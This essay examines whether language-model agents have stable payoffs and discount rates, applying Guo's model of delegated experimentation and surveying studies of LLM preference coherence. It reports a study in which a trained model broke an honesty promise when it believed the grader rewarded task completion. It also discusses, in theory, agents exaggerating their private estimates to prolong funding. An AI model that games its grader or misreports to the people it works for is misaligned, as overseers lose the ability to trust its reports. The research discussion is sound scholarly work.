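# Whether trained AI agents have payoffs and discount rates that delegation theory can model

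## What delegation theory assumes and what a language-model agent is

Delegation theory is the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party hands a task to another whose interests differ from its own. The principal hands over the task and bears its costs and benefits, and the agent carries it out. For example, a battery company might have an AI agent look for an additive that makes its cells last longer. The agent is a language model that uses software tools to read papers, run simulations and order lab tests, and it picks what to try next. Nobody knows whether the family of additives it is testing can work. Every month costs money, and every month without a result makes success look less likely. The company must either decide when the agent should stop or leave that decision to the agent.

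Economists call this kind of spending experimentation, because the company pays to find out whether a line of work is any good. Suppose, for example, that the additives are equally likely to be good or useless. Good ones have a 20% chance of yielding a breakthrough each month, and useless ones never yield one. Each month costs 250,000 dollars, and a breakthrough, which ends the project, is worth 5 million dollars to the company. If p is the probability that the additives are good, another month brings in 0.2 × p × 5 million dollars on average. This covers the month's cost only if p is at least 25%, so 25% is the company's stopping threshold, the probability below which it prefers to give up. Each failed month lowers p, from 50% at the start to 44% after one month, 29% after four and just under 25% after five. The company should therefore stop after five failed months. It has no reason to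 fund a month that loses money on average in the hope of a better one later, because each further failure lowers p.

### Payoffs, private information and incentives

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, expressed as a number the player tries to maximize. Suppose the agent counts the same monthly cost as the company but treats a breakthrough as worth 10 million dollars. Its threshold is then one eighth, and it would continue for nine months, while the company would stop at five. Economists would call the agent biased toward continuing.

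A player's discount rate is how fast a payoff loses value to that player as it is delayed. At 10% a year, $5 million received in two years is worth about $4.1 million now. If the company had to wait two years to be paid for a breakthrough, its threshold would rise to about 30% and it would stop after four months. A player with a different discount rate would stop at a different time, even if it agreed with the company about everything else.

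Different payoffs would do little harm if the company could see everything, since it could track p itself and end the project at 25%. But the company has read only a summary, while the agent has read the raw data. This combination of diverging interests and one-sided information is the principal-agent problem. In the textbook case described in *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), the principal cannot observe effort, so the agent cuts corners, which economists call moral hazard. The agent's characteristics can also be hidden. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea from agency theory to a company that adopts a pre-trained model without knowing how well its behavior matches the company's aims. The battery company's situation is closest to the one in *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021), where a biased agent starts out knowing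 no more than the principal and then learns in private whether the project is profitable.

The principal can respond by testing an agent before hiring it, monitoring its work, or paying for results. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) analyzes long-term contracts that pay for results when the agent's ability, effort and knowledge of the project are all hidden. The principal can also restrict the agent's actions or choose what to tell it. A survey by Horner and Skrzypacz describes this last approach.

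Whatever tool the principal uses, it has to anticipate how the agent will respond. Suppose the company asks the agent for its own estimate of p at the start, and promises to fund the work until that estimate, updated month by month, falls below one quarter. An agent that believes the chance is one half gets five months if it reports honestly and nine if it claims two thirds. Nine months is how long it wants to continue, so the rule gives it a reason to exaggerate.

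A rule is incentive compatible when the agent does best for itself by making the report or choice the principal intended. A fixed limit of five months is incentive compatible because no report can change it, but it wastes what the agent knows, since a line of work with excellent early data gets the same five months as a nearly hopeless one. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, Guo (2016) found that when the agent values successes more than the principal does and privately knows how promising the work is, the principal's best rule is a cutoff that leaves pessimistic agents free and constrains optimistic ones.

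### How developers make and run a language-model agent

The agent in these models already has its payoffs, but a language model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The two models in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) were pre-trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to finish a task.

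Next, in post-training, DeepSeek-AI trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and agent work. Each specialist learned first from examples, then from reinforcement learning, in which an automatic score for each attempt determines how the weights change. Finally, the company trained a single model to match the specialists' output. The model that customers use therefore partly imitates the models that received the rewards, which puts one more step between any reward and whatever the finished model may be said to want.

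Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older form, in which an episode is one prompt and one response. When training agents, an episode has many steps, and the general formula for what the training maximizes adds up the rewards from all of them, with a discount factor that shrinks the later ones. That factor is a setting in the training algorithm and doesn't establish whether the trained model discounts anything.

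*Sandman* (2026), which covers the infrastructure for this kind of training, describes a typical coding episode. The model receives a problem report from a software project and a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage. It runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the training software copies its changes into a fresh sandbox, runs tests there, and uses the results to produce the reward. The software then discards both environments. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle of attempt, score and update on a platform made up of several large units. One unit alone serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day.

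An episode can end because the model stops or, as in *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), because it runs out of its allowed turns or text. Some training software, such as the system in *Rufus-Air* (2026), labels each attempt by how it ended, so that a finished task is not mistaken for an exhausted budget.

Pu and colleagues describe how the score changes the model. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every value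 is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. The reward doesn't depend on the number of turns, so an attempt that passes after five turns gets the same reward as one that passes after fifty, whereas the battery company pays for every month.

To put a trained model to work, a company writes a prompt that states the goal and often gives the model a persona, a character to enact. The model works through a scaffold, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the tools, and the code combining them with the model, that let it plan, remember and act. For the battery company's agent, the scaffold would include access to the simulator and the lab's ordering system, notes from earlier sessions, a limit on the number of steps and a way to declare the project over. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while the agent works, and it receives no reward from a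 test suite when it stops. The reward used in training is a signal that changed the model, and the deployed model need not seek it, as Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

### Three meanings of "the agent has payoffs"

If the training reward is not necessarily the agent's payoff, we have to establish whether the agent has a payoff and, if so, what it is. "The agent has payoffs" can mean three different things.

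The claim that an agent has payoffs can be descriptive, meaning that numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent nearly always picks the outcome with the higher number. This modest claim often holds for language models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's answers. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. Numbers obtained this way are called elicited utilities.

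The statement that an agent has payoffs can be a claim about computation, namely that something inside the agent works out which action serves some end and then selects that action. A chess program does this when it searches possible moves for one that leads to a win. To establish the claim for a language model, researchers would have to know what happens inside the model. Its written reasoning is an unreliable guide because it often does not correspond clearly to what the model finally does, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

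It can also be the claim that the agent's behavior changes when the stakes change, which is the claim that incentive results need. Suppose the battery company finds a way to charge its biased agent the equivalent of an extra 250,000 dollars a month in something the agent cares about. The agent's threshold rises from one eighth to one quarter, and it stops after five months, when the company wants it to. The charge works only because the agent's stopping point depends on what continuing costs it.

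Before the charge, an observer could not have distinguished the agent from a program that always quits after nine fruitless months. The program's behavior would exactly fit the description "values a breakthrough at 10 million dollars", but it would still run for nine months after the charge was introduced. So a utility function can describe an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives, and observing more choices under the old stakes would never reveal the difference. Computation doesn't guarantee that an agent responds to the stakes a principal controls either, since the chess program computes its moves but no bonus will make it play for a draw.

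This gap appears in real models. After fitting models' rankings of outcomes, Zhou and Ackerman gave the same models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, since 77% of the time they preferred texts written when the models were simply urged to do well. A principal can evidently learn very little from a model's ranking about whether offering an outcome will improve the model's work.

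Other stakes do change behavior. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the automatic grader rewards, then gave the copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. This is responsiveness in the full sense, and it shows that some models, after enough training, do act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. Turner's point is therefore safest in the form "need not seek reward".

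There is also some evidence from economic games that models respond to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models respond to contracts and to what others can observe. In one, by Kirshner and colleagues, models playing the principal favored enforceable incentive contracts over trust, and more deliberation brought play closer to the theoretical prediction. But a model trained on a great deal of economics could choose a high effort level in a game without working harder on an actual task.

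Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend treating AI agents as rational players, arguing that the assumption will only become more accurate as models improve. They concede that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives is "less clear" than human workers' and depends on training. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, counts something as an incentive only if it enters the agent's payoff or the set of things it can do, and the agent's behavior depends on it. In Su's 240 test runs, with two models and 60 tasks, incentive language in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that changed the resources available for each task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but extra computing power would help even a model that does not respond to incentives.

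A model's responsiveness therefore has to be established separately for each kind of stake and each kind of behavior. A model that changes its behavior to suit a grader may still ignore a bonus, and neither fact is enough to predict what it would do in the sixth month of a failing project if continuing became more expensive.

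## How Guo's model uses the agent's payoffs and discount rate

Guo's article (*American Economic Review*, August 2016) is about a principal who cannot pay the agent for results and can only limit what it does. Guo looked for the limits that use the agent's private knowledge while restraining its bias toward continuing.

### The two tasks and the two players

At every moment the agent divides one unit of a resource, such as the lab's time, between a safe task and a risky one. For the battery company, the safe task might be refining the cells it already sells, which brings steady, predictable gains, and the risky task is testing the new additives. If the additives are good, successes arrive at random, averaging λ per month when the agent puts the whole resource into testing, and if they are bad, none ever arrives. The first success therefore proves that the additives are good. Unlike the breakthrough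 in the last section's example, it doesn't end the project, and more successes can follow for as long as the testing continues.

Write s for what a month of the safe task is worth to a player, and h for what a success is worth. A month on good additives is then worth λh on average. Guo assumes that λh is greater than s for both players, so they would agree on what to do if they knew whether the additives were good. They disagree only because they don't know, and the size of the disagreement depends on each player's benefit-cost ratio:

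η = (λh − s) / s

Each player's ratio is the net gain from working on good additives divided by the safe income the player gives up to do so. The agent's ratio, ηₐ, is higher than the principal's, ηₚ. Guo suggests this could be because the resources are costly to the principal, the project is only one of the principal's many responsibilities, or a success helps the agent's career.

The agent also starts with private information about how likely the additives are to be good. Guo calls the probability it assigns θ, the agent's type. The principal knows only how likely each value of θ is. From then on, both players see how the agent divides the resource and when successes arrive. The model would fit the battery company if the company saw every test result and the agent's only advantage was what it had concluded from the literature before the first test. Escobar and Zhang point out that much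 depends on this assumption. In Guo's model, both players turn to the risky task as soon as a success shows that it is good. Escobar and Zhang instead let the agent keep learning in private, and the principal then has to delay even an investment that both players know to be right, because otherwise the agent would claim good news it didn't have.

The principal knows ηₐ. Guo leaves hidden information about more than one thing to future work. The principal can commit at the start to a rule for how the agent may use the resource.

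Each player ranks these rules by its expected discounted payoff:

U = E ∫ r e^(−rt) [(1 − πₜ)s + πₜλhω] dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

Here πₜ is the share of the resource on the risky task at time t, and ω is 1 if the additives are good and 0 if they are bad. The factor e^(−rt) applies the discount rate, r. If r is 0.1 per month, a payoff loses half its value in about seven months. The r at the front only rescales the total, so that doing the safe task forever is worth exactly s. The players can have different s and h, but r is the same for both.

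### When each player would stop

If a player thinks the additives are good with probability p, and the agent tests them for a short time dt without success, Bayes' rule lowers p by λp(1 − p)dt. This is because good additives produce no success in that time with probability 1 − λdt, and bad ones never succeed. Over t months of testing without success, the odds p/(1 − p) are multiplied by e^(−λt). The first success raises p to 1.

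Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, worked out when a player acting alone should give up. A player who cared only about the present would compare pλh, the average value of the risky task right now, with s, and would quit once p fell below s/(λh), which equals 1/(1 + η). A player who cares about the future should hold on for longer, because a success would reveal a good task that it could go on using. The stopping threshold for such a player is

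p∗ = r / (r + (λ + r)η)

Suppose λ is 1 per month, r is 0.1, and both players start with a probability of one half. Let η be 0.5 for the company and 2 for the agent, so good additives are worth 1.5 times as much as the safe task to the company and three times as much to the agent. The company's threshold is 0.154 and the agent's is 0.043. At its threshold, the company expects the additives to bring in only 23% of what the safe task would, and the chance of discovering that they are good makes up the difference.

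The time it takes to reach the threshold without a success is

τ = (1/λ) ln[ θ/(1 − θ) × (λ + r)η/r ]

which gives 1.70 months for the company and 3.09 months for the agent. The agent's additional 1.39 months raise the chance of at least one success from 41% to 48%. This is worth the cost to the agent but not to the company.

When we subtract one stopping time from the other, θ and r both drop out. The gap is ln(ηₐ/ηₚ)/λ, or ln(4)/λ in this example, at any shared discount rate for which both players experiment. At r = 0.01 the company would stop after 3.92 months and the agent after 5.31. At r = 0.5 they would stop after 0.41 and 1.79 months. Once r reaches 1, the company wouldn't start but the agent still would. A fully myopic agent, with no interest in the future, would continue for 0.69 months, and a perfectly patient one would never stop.

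When the two players share a discount rate, the payoffs alone determine how far apart the players are, and the discount rate moves both stopping times together. This no longer holds if their discount rates differ. An agent with the company's η but more patience would also stop late, so we can't infer what the agent values from a late stop alone.

### Why both players need the same discount rate

A rule for using the resource can be complicated. It might tell the agent to work on the additives until the second success, say, and then spend a third of its time on them. Guo made the problem manageable by showing that two numbers contain everything either player cares about in any such rule. The first, w₁, is the discounted share of the resource that goes to the risky task if the additives are good. The second, w₀, is the same share if they are bad. A player's gain over doing the safe task forever,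 as a fraction of s, is then

θηw₁ − (1 − θ)w₀

Suppose the agent gives up at time T if it has had no success by then, and otherwise stays with the additives forever. Then w₁ is 1 − e^(−(λ + r)T) and w₀ is 1 − e^(−rT). Each player's best T is the τ given above. If the agent stops at 1.70 months, w₁ is 0.85, w₀ is 0.16, and the company gains 13.3% over the safe task. If the agent stops when it likes, w₁ rises to 0.97 and w₀ to 0.27, and the company's gain falls to 10.9%. Giving the agent full freedom therefore reduces the company's gain by a little under a fifth.

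Both totals contain r, so the same totals can describe a rule for both players only if the players have the same r. For example, suppose the company's r is 0.1, the agent's is 0.2, and they are comparing two plans that ignore all results. In the early plan, the agent works on the additives only for the first 6.93 months, and in the late plan it starts after 6.93 months and continues forever. At r = 0.1, w₁ and w₀ are both 0.5 under either plan, so the company has no reason to prefer one. At r = 0.2, both totals are 0.75 for the early plan and 0.25 for the late one, so an agent with η = 2 and θ = 0.5 would gain 37.5% from the early plan and 12.5% from the late one. The company's totals would be the same for two plans that the agent values very differently, so Guo's proof would need separate totals for each player.

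Some results about delegation hold even when discount rates differ. Escobar and Zhang note that their results keep the same general form as long as the principal is at least as patient as the agent. If the agent is more patient, the principal's best rule leaves part of the decision to chance. Their agent wants to act too early, while Guo's wants to act too late, so this doesn't settle what would happen in Guo's model, but it does show that a difference in patience can change what kind of rule is best. Such a difference can also reverse the conflict. In *Dynamic Delegation*, a draft Zhong co-wrote, a long-lived principal delegates experimentation to a series of agents who each live for one period, and the principal has more reason to experiment than they do.

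### Why less optimistic agents imitate more optimistic ones

If the company asks for θ and applies its own stopping time to the agent's answer, the agent has the same reason to exaggerate as in the last section. An agent whose θ is 50% gets the 3.09 months it wants by reporting 80%, and one whose θ is 20% would report 50%. Both multiply their true odds by ηₐ/ηₚ, which is 4 here. The company can't undo this by dividing the reported odds by four, because the agent could then multiply its true odds by sixteen.

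If w₁(θ) and w₀(θ) are the totals that follow a report of θ, the rule is incentive compatible when

[θ/(1 − θ)] ηₐw₁(θ) − w₀(θ) ≥ [θ/(1 − θ)] ηₐw₁(θ′) − w₀(θ′)

for every true θ and every possible report θ′. The left side measures what an agent gets from the truth, and the right side what it would get from claiming to be θ′. The agent has to know its own θ, foresee what each report would lead to, and choose the report that serves it best. Its odds and its benefit-cost ratio enter only as a product, so an agent at 50% with η = 2 makes the same choices as one at 80% with η = 0.5. This is why the company has to know ηₐ before it can learn anything about θ from what the agent does.

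### The cutoff and the deadline

The cutoff in Guo's rule is a starting probability, θ∗. Agents below it may do whatever they like, and the rule treats those above it as if they had started at θ∗. The company doesn't need to ask for a report. It can set a deadline at the time when an agent at θ∗ would choose to stop, and allow the agent to stop earlier. A pessimistic agent will stop early, and an optimistic one will work until the deadline.

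A success removes the deadline, because it proves that the additives are good and both players now want to continue. If bad additives also succeed from time to time, a success is only evidence that the additives are good, and it postpones the deadline. Suppose good additives succeed once a month on average and bad ones once every five months. A success then multiplies the odds that the additives are good by five. It takes about two months of failure to bring the odds back down, so each success extends the deadline by about two months. Guo's proof covers this case and a broader family of noisy results. Guo gives as an example of the principle Google Wave, which Google canceled in August 2010 after it failed to reach a goal that executives had set.

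Because the deadline binds every agent above the cutoff θ∗, the company chooses θ∗ so that an agent at θ∗ wants to stop when the company would want to stop if it knew only that the agent's θ was θ∗ or higher. If θ is equally likely to be anything between 10% and 90%, the cutoff is 25.4% and the deadline is 2.02 months. Agents above the cutoff have an average θ of 57.7%, and at that probability the company would want to continue for 2.02 months.

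| Agent's initial probability | Company wants | Agent wants | Agent stops under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.32 months | 1.70 months | 1.70 months |
| 50% | 1.70 months | 3.09 months | 2.02 months |
| 57.7% | 2.02 months | 3.40 months | 2.02 months |
| 90% | 3.90 months | 5.29 months | 2.02 months |

Pessimistic agents therefore experiment for too long from the company's point of view, and the most optimistic ones stop too early. The agent at 50% is above the cutoff but still experiments too long, by about a third of a month instead of 1.39 months. The agent at 90% stops nearly two months earlier than the company would like. The company accepts this because any longer deadline would be open to every agent above the cutoff, including many it would rather stop.

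*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) found the same pattern for people who want to limit their own future spending but may also learn of good reasons to spend. The best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, and everyone whose urge to spend is above some point saves the same amount. This is because the people with the strongest urge, if left free, would spend more than the planner would want under any circumstances. In the battery example, the company would never want more than 3.90 months, even with the most optimistic agent possible. Every agent above 69% wants longer than that, so the company gains nothing by letting these agents choose their own stopping times.

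### Why the principal has no reason to break the rule

Guo also showed that the rule is time consistent, meaning that the principal would still choose to follow it at every later point, even though the principal keeps learning about the agent. For example, each week that the agent continues, the company can rule out the most pessimistic agents, which would have stopped by then.

After one month without a success, the agents still working are those that began with probabilities between 11% and 90%. Given the month of failure, the company puts the chance that the additives are good at 27%, well above its threshold of 15.4%, so it doesn't want to step in. At 2.02 months the chance has fallen to exactly 15.4%, and the company wants to stop when the rule requires it.

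An agent that stops early reveals that it ran longer than the company wanted. If it stops after 1.70 months, the company can work out that it began at 20% and that the company would have preferred it to stop after 0.32 months, but that time has passed. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, explain that the principal doesn't need the power to commit because the agent's behavior reveals its information only when the principal can no longer use it against the agent.

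This protection disappears if the agent has the opposite bias and wants to stop too early. To learn what the agent knows, the company might have to promise to let it stop. But once the agent stopped, it would have revealed how promising it thought the work was, and the company would want to break its promise and continue, which it still could. Guo found that the best rule for this kind of agent is not time consistent. A company that relies on this protection therefore has to be right about the direction of its agent's bias.

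### When a simple deadline is not the best rule

Guo proved that the cutoff rule is best under a condition on how common the different types of agent are. If f(θ) is the density of agents at θ and f′(θ) is its slope, the condition is

ηₐ/(ηₐ − ηₚ) ≥ (3θ − 1) − θ(1 − θ) f′(θ)/f(θ)

for every θ up to the cutoff. In the example the left side is 1.33. The slope is zero because all values of θ are equally likely, and the right side never rises above −0.24, so the condition holds easily. It could fail if agents became rare very quickly as θ rose. At θ = 20%, the density would have to fall by about 11% with each additional percentage point.

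Such a steep fall could make it worthwhile for the company to forbid some stopping times. Suppose it forbade the agent to stop between 1 month and 1.5 months. Agents that would have stopped in that window must now choose one end of it. Some stop at 1 month, which the company likes, and others go on to 1.5 months, which it doesn't. If the first group is much larger, the company gains, and a single deadline with full freedom before it is no longer the best rule. Amador and colleagues needed a similar condition, because when one group of people is rare enough, a plan that deliberately wastes some of that group's money can be worthwhile if it keeps others from imitating them. Guo's condition weakens as the two players' ratios get closer, since its left side then grows without limit.

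The condition concerns the principal's beliefs about which agents it might face. Most of the other assumptions concern the agent itself, and the table shows which results use them.

| Result | What it assumes about the agent |
| --- | --- |
| The agent stops at the threshold p∗ | It has fixed values for success and for the safe task, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and discounts the future at a constant rate |
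| It stops ln(ηₐ/ηₚ)/λ later than the principal would | Its η is higher than the principal's, and its discount rate and starting probability are the same |
| Two discounted totals describe any rule | It has the same discount rate as the principal and cares only about expected payoffs |
| Less optimistic agents imitate more optimistic ones | It knows θ, foresees what each report leads to, and picks the report that pays it most |
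| A cutoff is the best rule | It chooses what is best for itself from whatever the rule allows, and the principal knows its η |
| Pessimistic agents can have full freedom | It stops by itself when its own probability reaches its own threshold |
| Successes should extend the deadline | It learns nothing about the project that the principal doesn't also see, apart from what it knew at the start |
| The principal never wants to change the rule | Its bias is toward continuing, and the time at which it stops reveals its θ |

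## Whether language models have stable preferences

Guo's agent stops at a predictable time because it puts one fixed value on a success and another on the safe task. A company would have to estimate these values for a language model from the model's choices, since it can't look them up. The estimate would help only if the same values also determined choices the company hadn't yet seen.

### What a utility function requires

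An agent's preferences must be complete and transitive for numbers to represent them. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. For a finite list of outcomes, these conditions guarantee a utility function, which gives A a higher number than B exactly when the agent prefers A to B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so assigning 3, 2 and 1 to A, B and C describes the same preferences as assigning them 1000, 2 and 1.

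Guo's model requires the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs as well as their order. The battery company and its agent both rank good additives first, the safe task second and bad additives last. η is the payoff gap between first and second divided by the gap between second and third. An agent with an η of 0.5 and one with an η of 2 would make the same choices among these outcomes if each outcome were certain.

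Choices between gambles can separate them. Expected utility theory, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses to evaluate language models, adds two conditions for gambles. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both gambles. An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximized its average utility, so the ratio of two utility gaps has a definite meaning. To find η, the company could measure the agent's threshold when only the current month counts. That threshold is 1/(1 + η), which is 67% for an η of 0.5 and 33% for an η of 2.

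### What a good fit establishes

Real choices are noisy, so researchers fit models that allow for noise. The Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome a score u and sets the chance of choosing i over j at

1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The Thurstone model instead draws each outcome's utility from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser takes the higher draw. The chance of choosing i over j is then

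Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers held back, one noisy ranking is a good summary of the choices among those outcomes, at least for that way of asking.

The gaps between the scores are harder to interpret because they reflect how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another. A Bradley-Terry gap of 1 means that the model picks the higher-scoring outcome 73% of the time. A model that always picks 11 dollars over 10 gets an enormous gap between them, although the difference is one dollar. Estimating η from the scores therefore requires further assumptions.

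A utility function that fits a model's choices well can also fail when a slightly different outcome is added. Suppose the battery company offers its model three outcomes: cells that last 20% longer (A), a 5% cut in factory costs (B) and a new two-year supply contract (C). The model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 97% of the time. Scores of 3.58, 1.39 and 0 reproduce all three figures. The company then adds A+, cells that last 30% longer. The model picks A+ over A 99% of the time, so the fitted scores imply that it should pick A+ over B more than 90% of the time. But it does so only 40% of the time, perhaps because a 30% improvement looks like an exaggeration. The model therefore prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, and no utility function can represent that cycle.

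The first three choices did not reveal this. Because only the differences between scores matter, the company fitted two free numbers to three percentages, leaving one percentage to test the fit. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that a fitted utility should be used to represent a model's attitude to risk only if it predicts the model's behavior well.

### Choices from a fixed list

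Mazeika, Yin and colleagues started this line of work with *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted a Thurstone model. The fitted utilities predicted new choices better for larger language models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also rated gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, which is the property that η depends on. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, rephrased them or placed them inside long software logs.

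Predictive accuracy has stayed high in newer models, where even the weakest of Zhou and Ackerman's 28 fits predicted 89% of held-out choices. Completeness is more doubtful, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the preferences models stated with the ones their choices revealed. When models could abstain in the revealed-preference test, they did so often enough that the correlation between stated and revealed preferences fell to around zero or below. Some of the completeness in these rankings therefore comes from the instruction to choose.

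The noise in a language model's choices doesn't always match what the fitted models assume, either. A language model might pick i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time. If those choices came from a single ranking with equal noise on every item, it would pick i over k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open models and found violations too large for any such ranking in nearly every case. Holding the wording and the order of the options fixed didn't remove them. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

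This is compatible with much of what Mazeika and colleagues found. Choices of 90%, 80% and 85% violate the rule without forming a cycle, and an accuracy score that records only which option is chosen more often would miss the violation. The Thurstone model they used also lets the noise differ between outcomes, which can explain some violations but not a cycle like the one with the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and draws one each time it answers. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one in Gemma 4 31B to almost five in DeepSeek-R1 14B. These rankings need not be separate sets of values, because OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five when asked which American city has more people, a question with only one correct order.

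### Changing the outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the A+ test on a large scale. They took statements from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing one property that makes the outcome better or worse. After people revised the versions and GPT-5.5 checked that each set of seven was clearly ordered, 100 sets remained. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative.

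Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the sequences had no reversal, ranging from 10.1% for the base model of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When the models saw two versions of the same statement side by side, they picked the stronger one about 97% of the time, but they did not consistently apply that ranking when comparing the versions with something else.

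The test is strict, because a single choice out of twenty can create a reversal. On average, a curve that moves in only one direction still accounted for about 93% of the variation. But a model also passes if it chooses the same option in every version. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had no reversal in 80% of its sequences, but only 58% showed a statistically clear trend, so at least a fifth passed without a clear trend.

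Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with scale. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern among the three sizes of GPT-5.4. The middle size did best, and they concluded that reasoning matters more than scale. The table shows the share of sequences without a reversal for each model they tested both ways.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
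| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot. Outside that family the gains were small, and GLM-4.5 got worse, so the conclusion rests mostly on one developer's models. Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of sequences about life and species had no reversal, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom, although these figures come from only four and three sets of statements, respectively.

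### Choosing a task and then doing it

When a model chooses an item such as a kayak, it doesn't receive the item, so the choice has no consequence. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, added a consequence by making 20 models start on whichever task they picked. In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. At the same length of output, the models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

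If a model dislikes repetitive work, and testing additives is repetitive, the battery agent might want to stop before the company does. Guo's best rule for an agent with that bias is one the company would later want to break. But the experiment doesn't establish the direction of a real agent's bias, because choosing a short task at the outset isn't the same as abandoning a long one midway.

Different models also had similar preferences. When they chose which of two questions to answer, the median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. Explaining concepts ranked high and recommending products ranked low. For professional tasks, ranked by industry, the median correlation was 0.53. Preferences shared across developers are unlikely to be random noise, but the similarity doesn't show that any one model's choices are consistent.

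More capable models had fewer cycles, as in *Utility Engineering*. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Part of this trend comes from position bias, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. Between two equally attractive professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first by 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward the second option when choosing questions and the first when choosing professional tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the models with the strongest biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for professional tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero in the 13 remaining models.

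Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a description of the choices, but the cause matters when estimating a payoff. Randomizing the order of the options averages out a position bias but does not remove a cycle in the model's values.

### The same decision in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested decisions that look more like an agent's work. In one of their three scenarios, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak and must intervene or wait for a legal review. They wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts in different words, combined each version with five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times on nine models.

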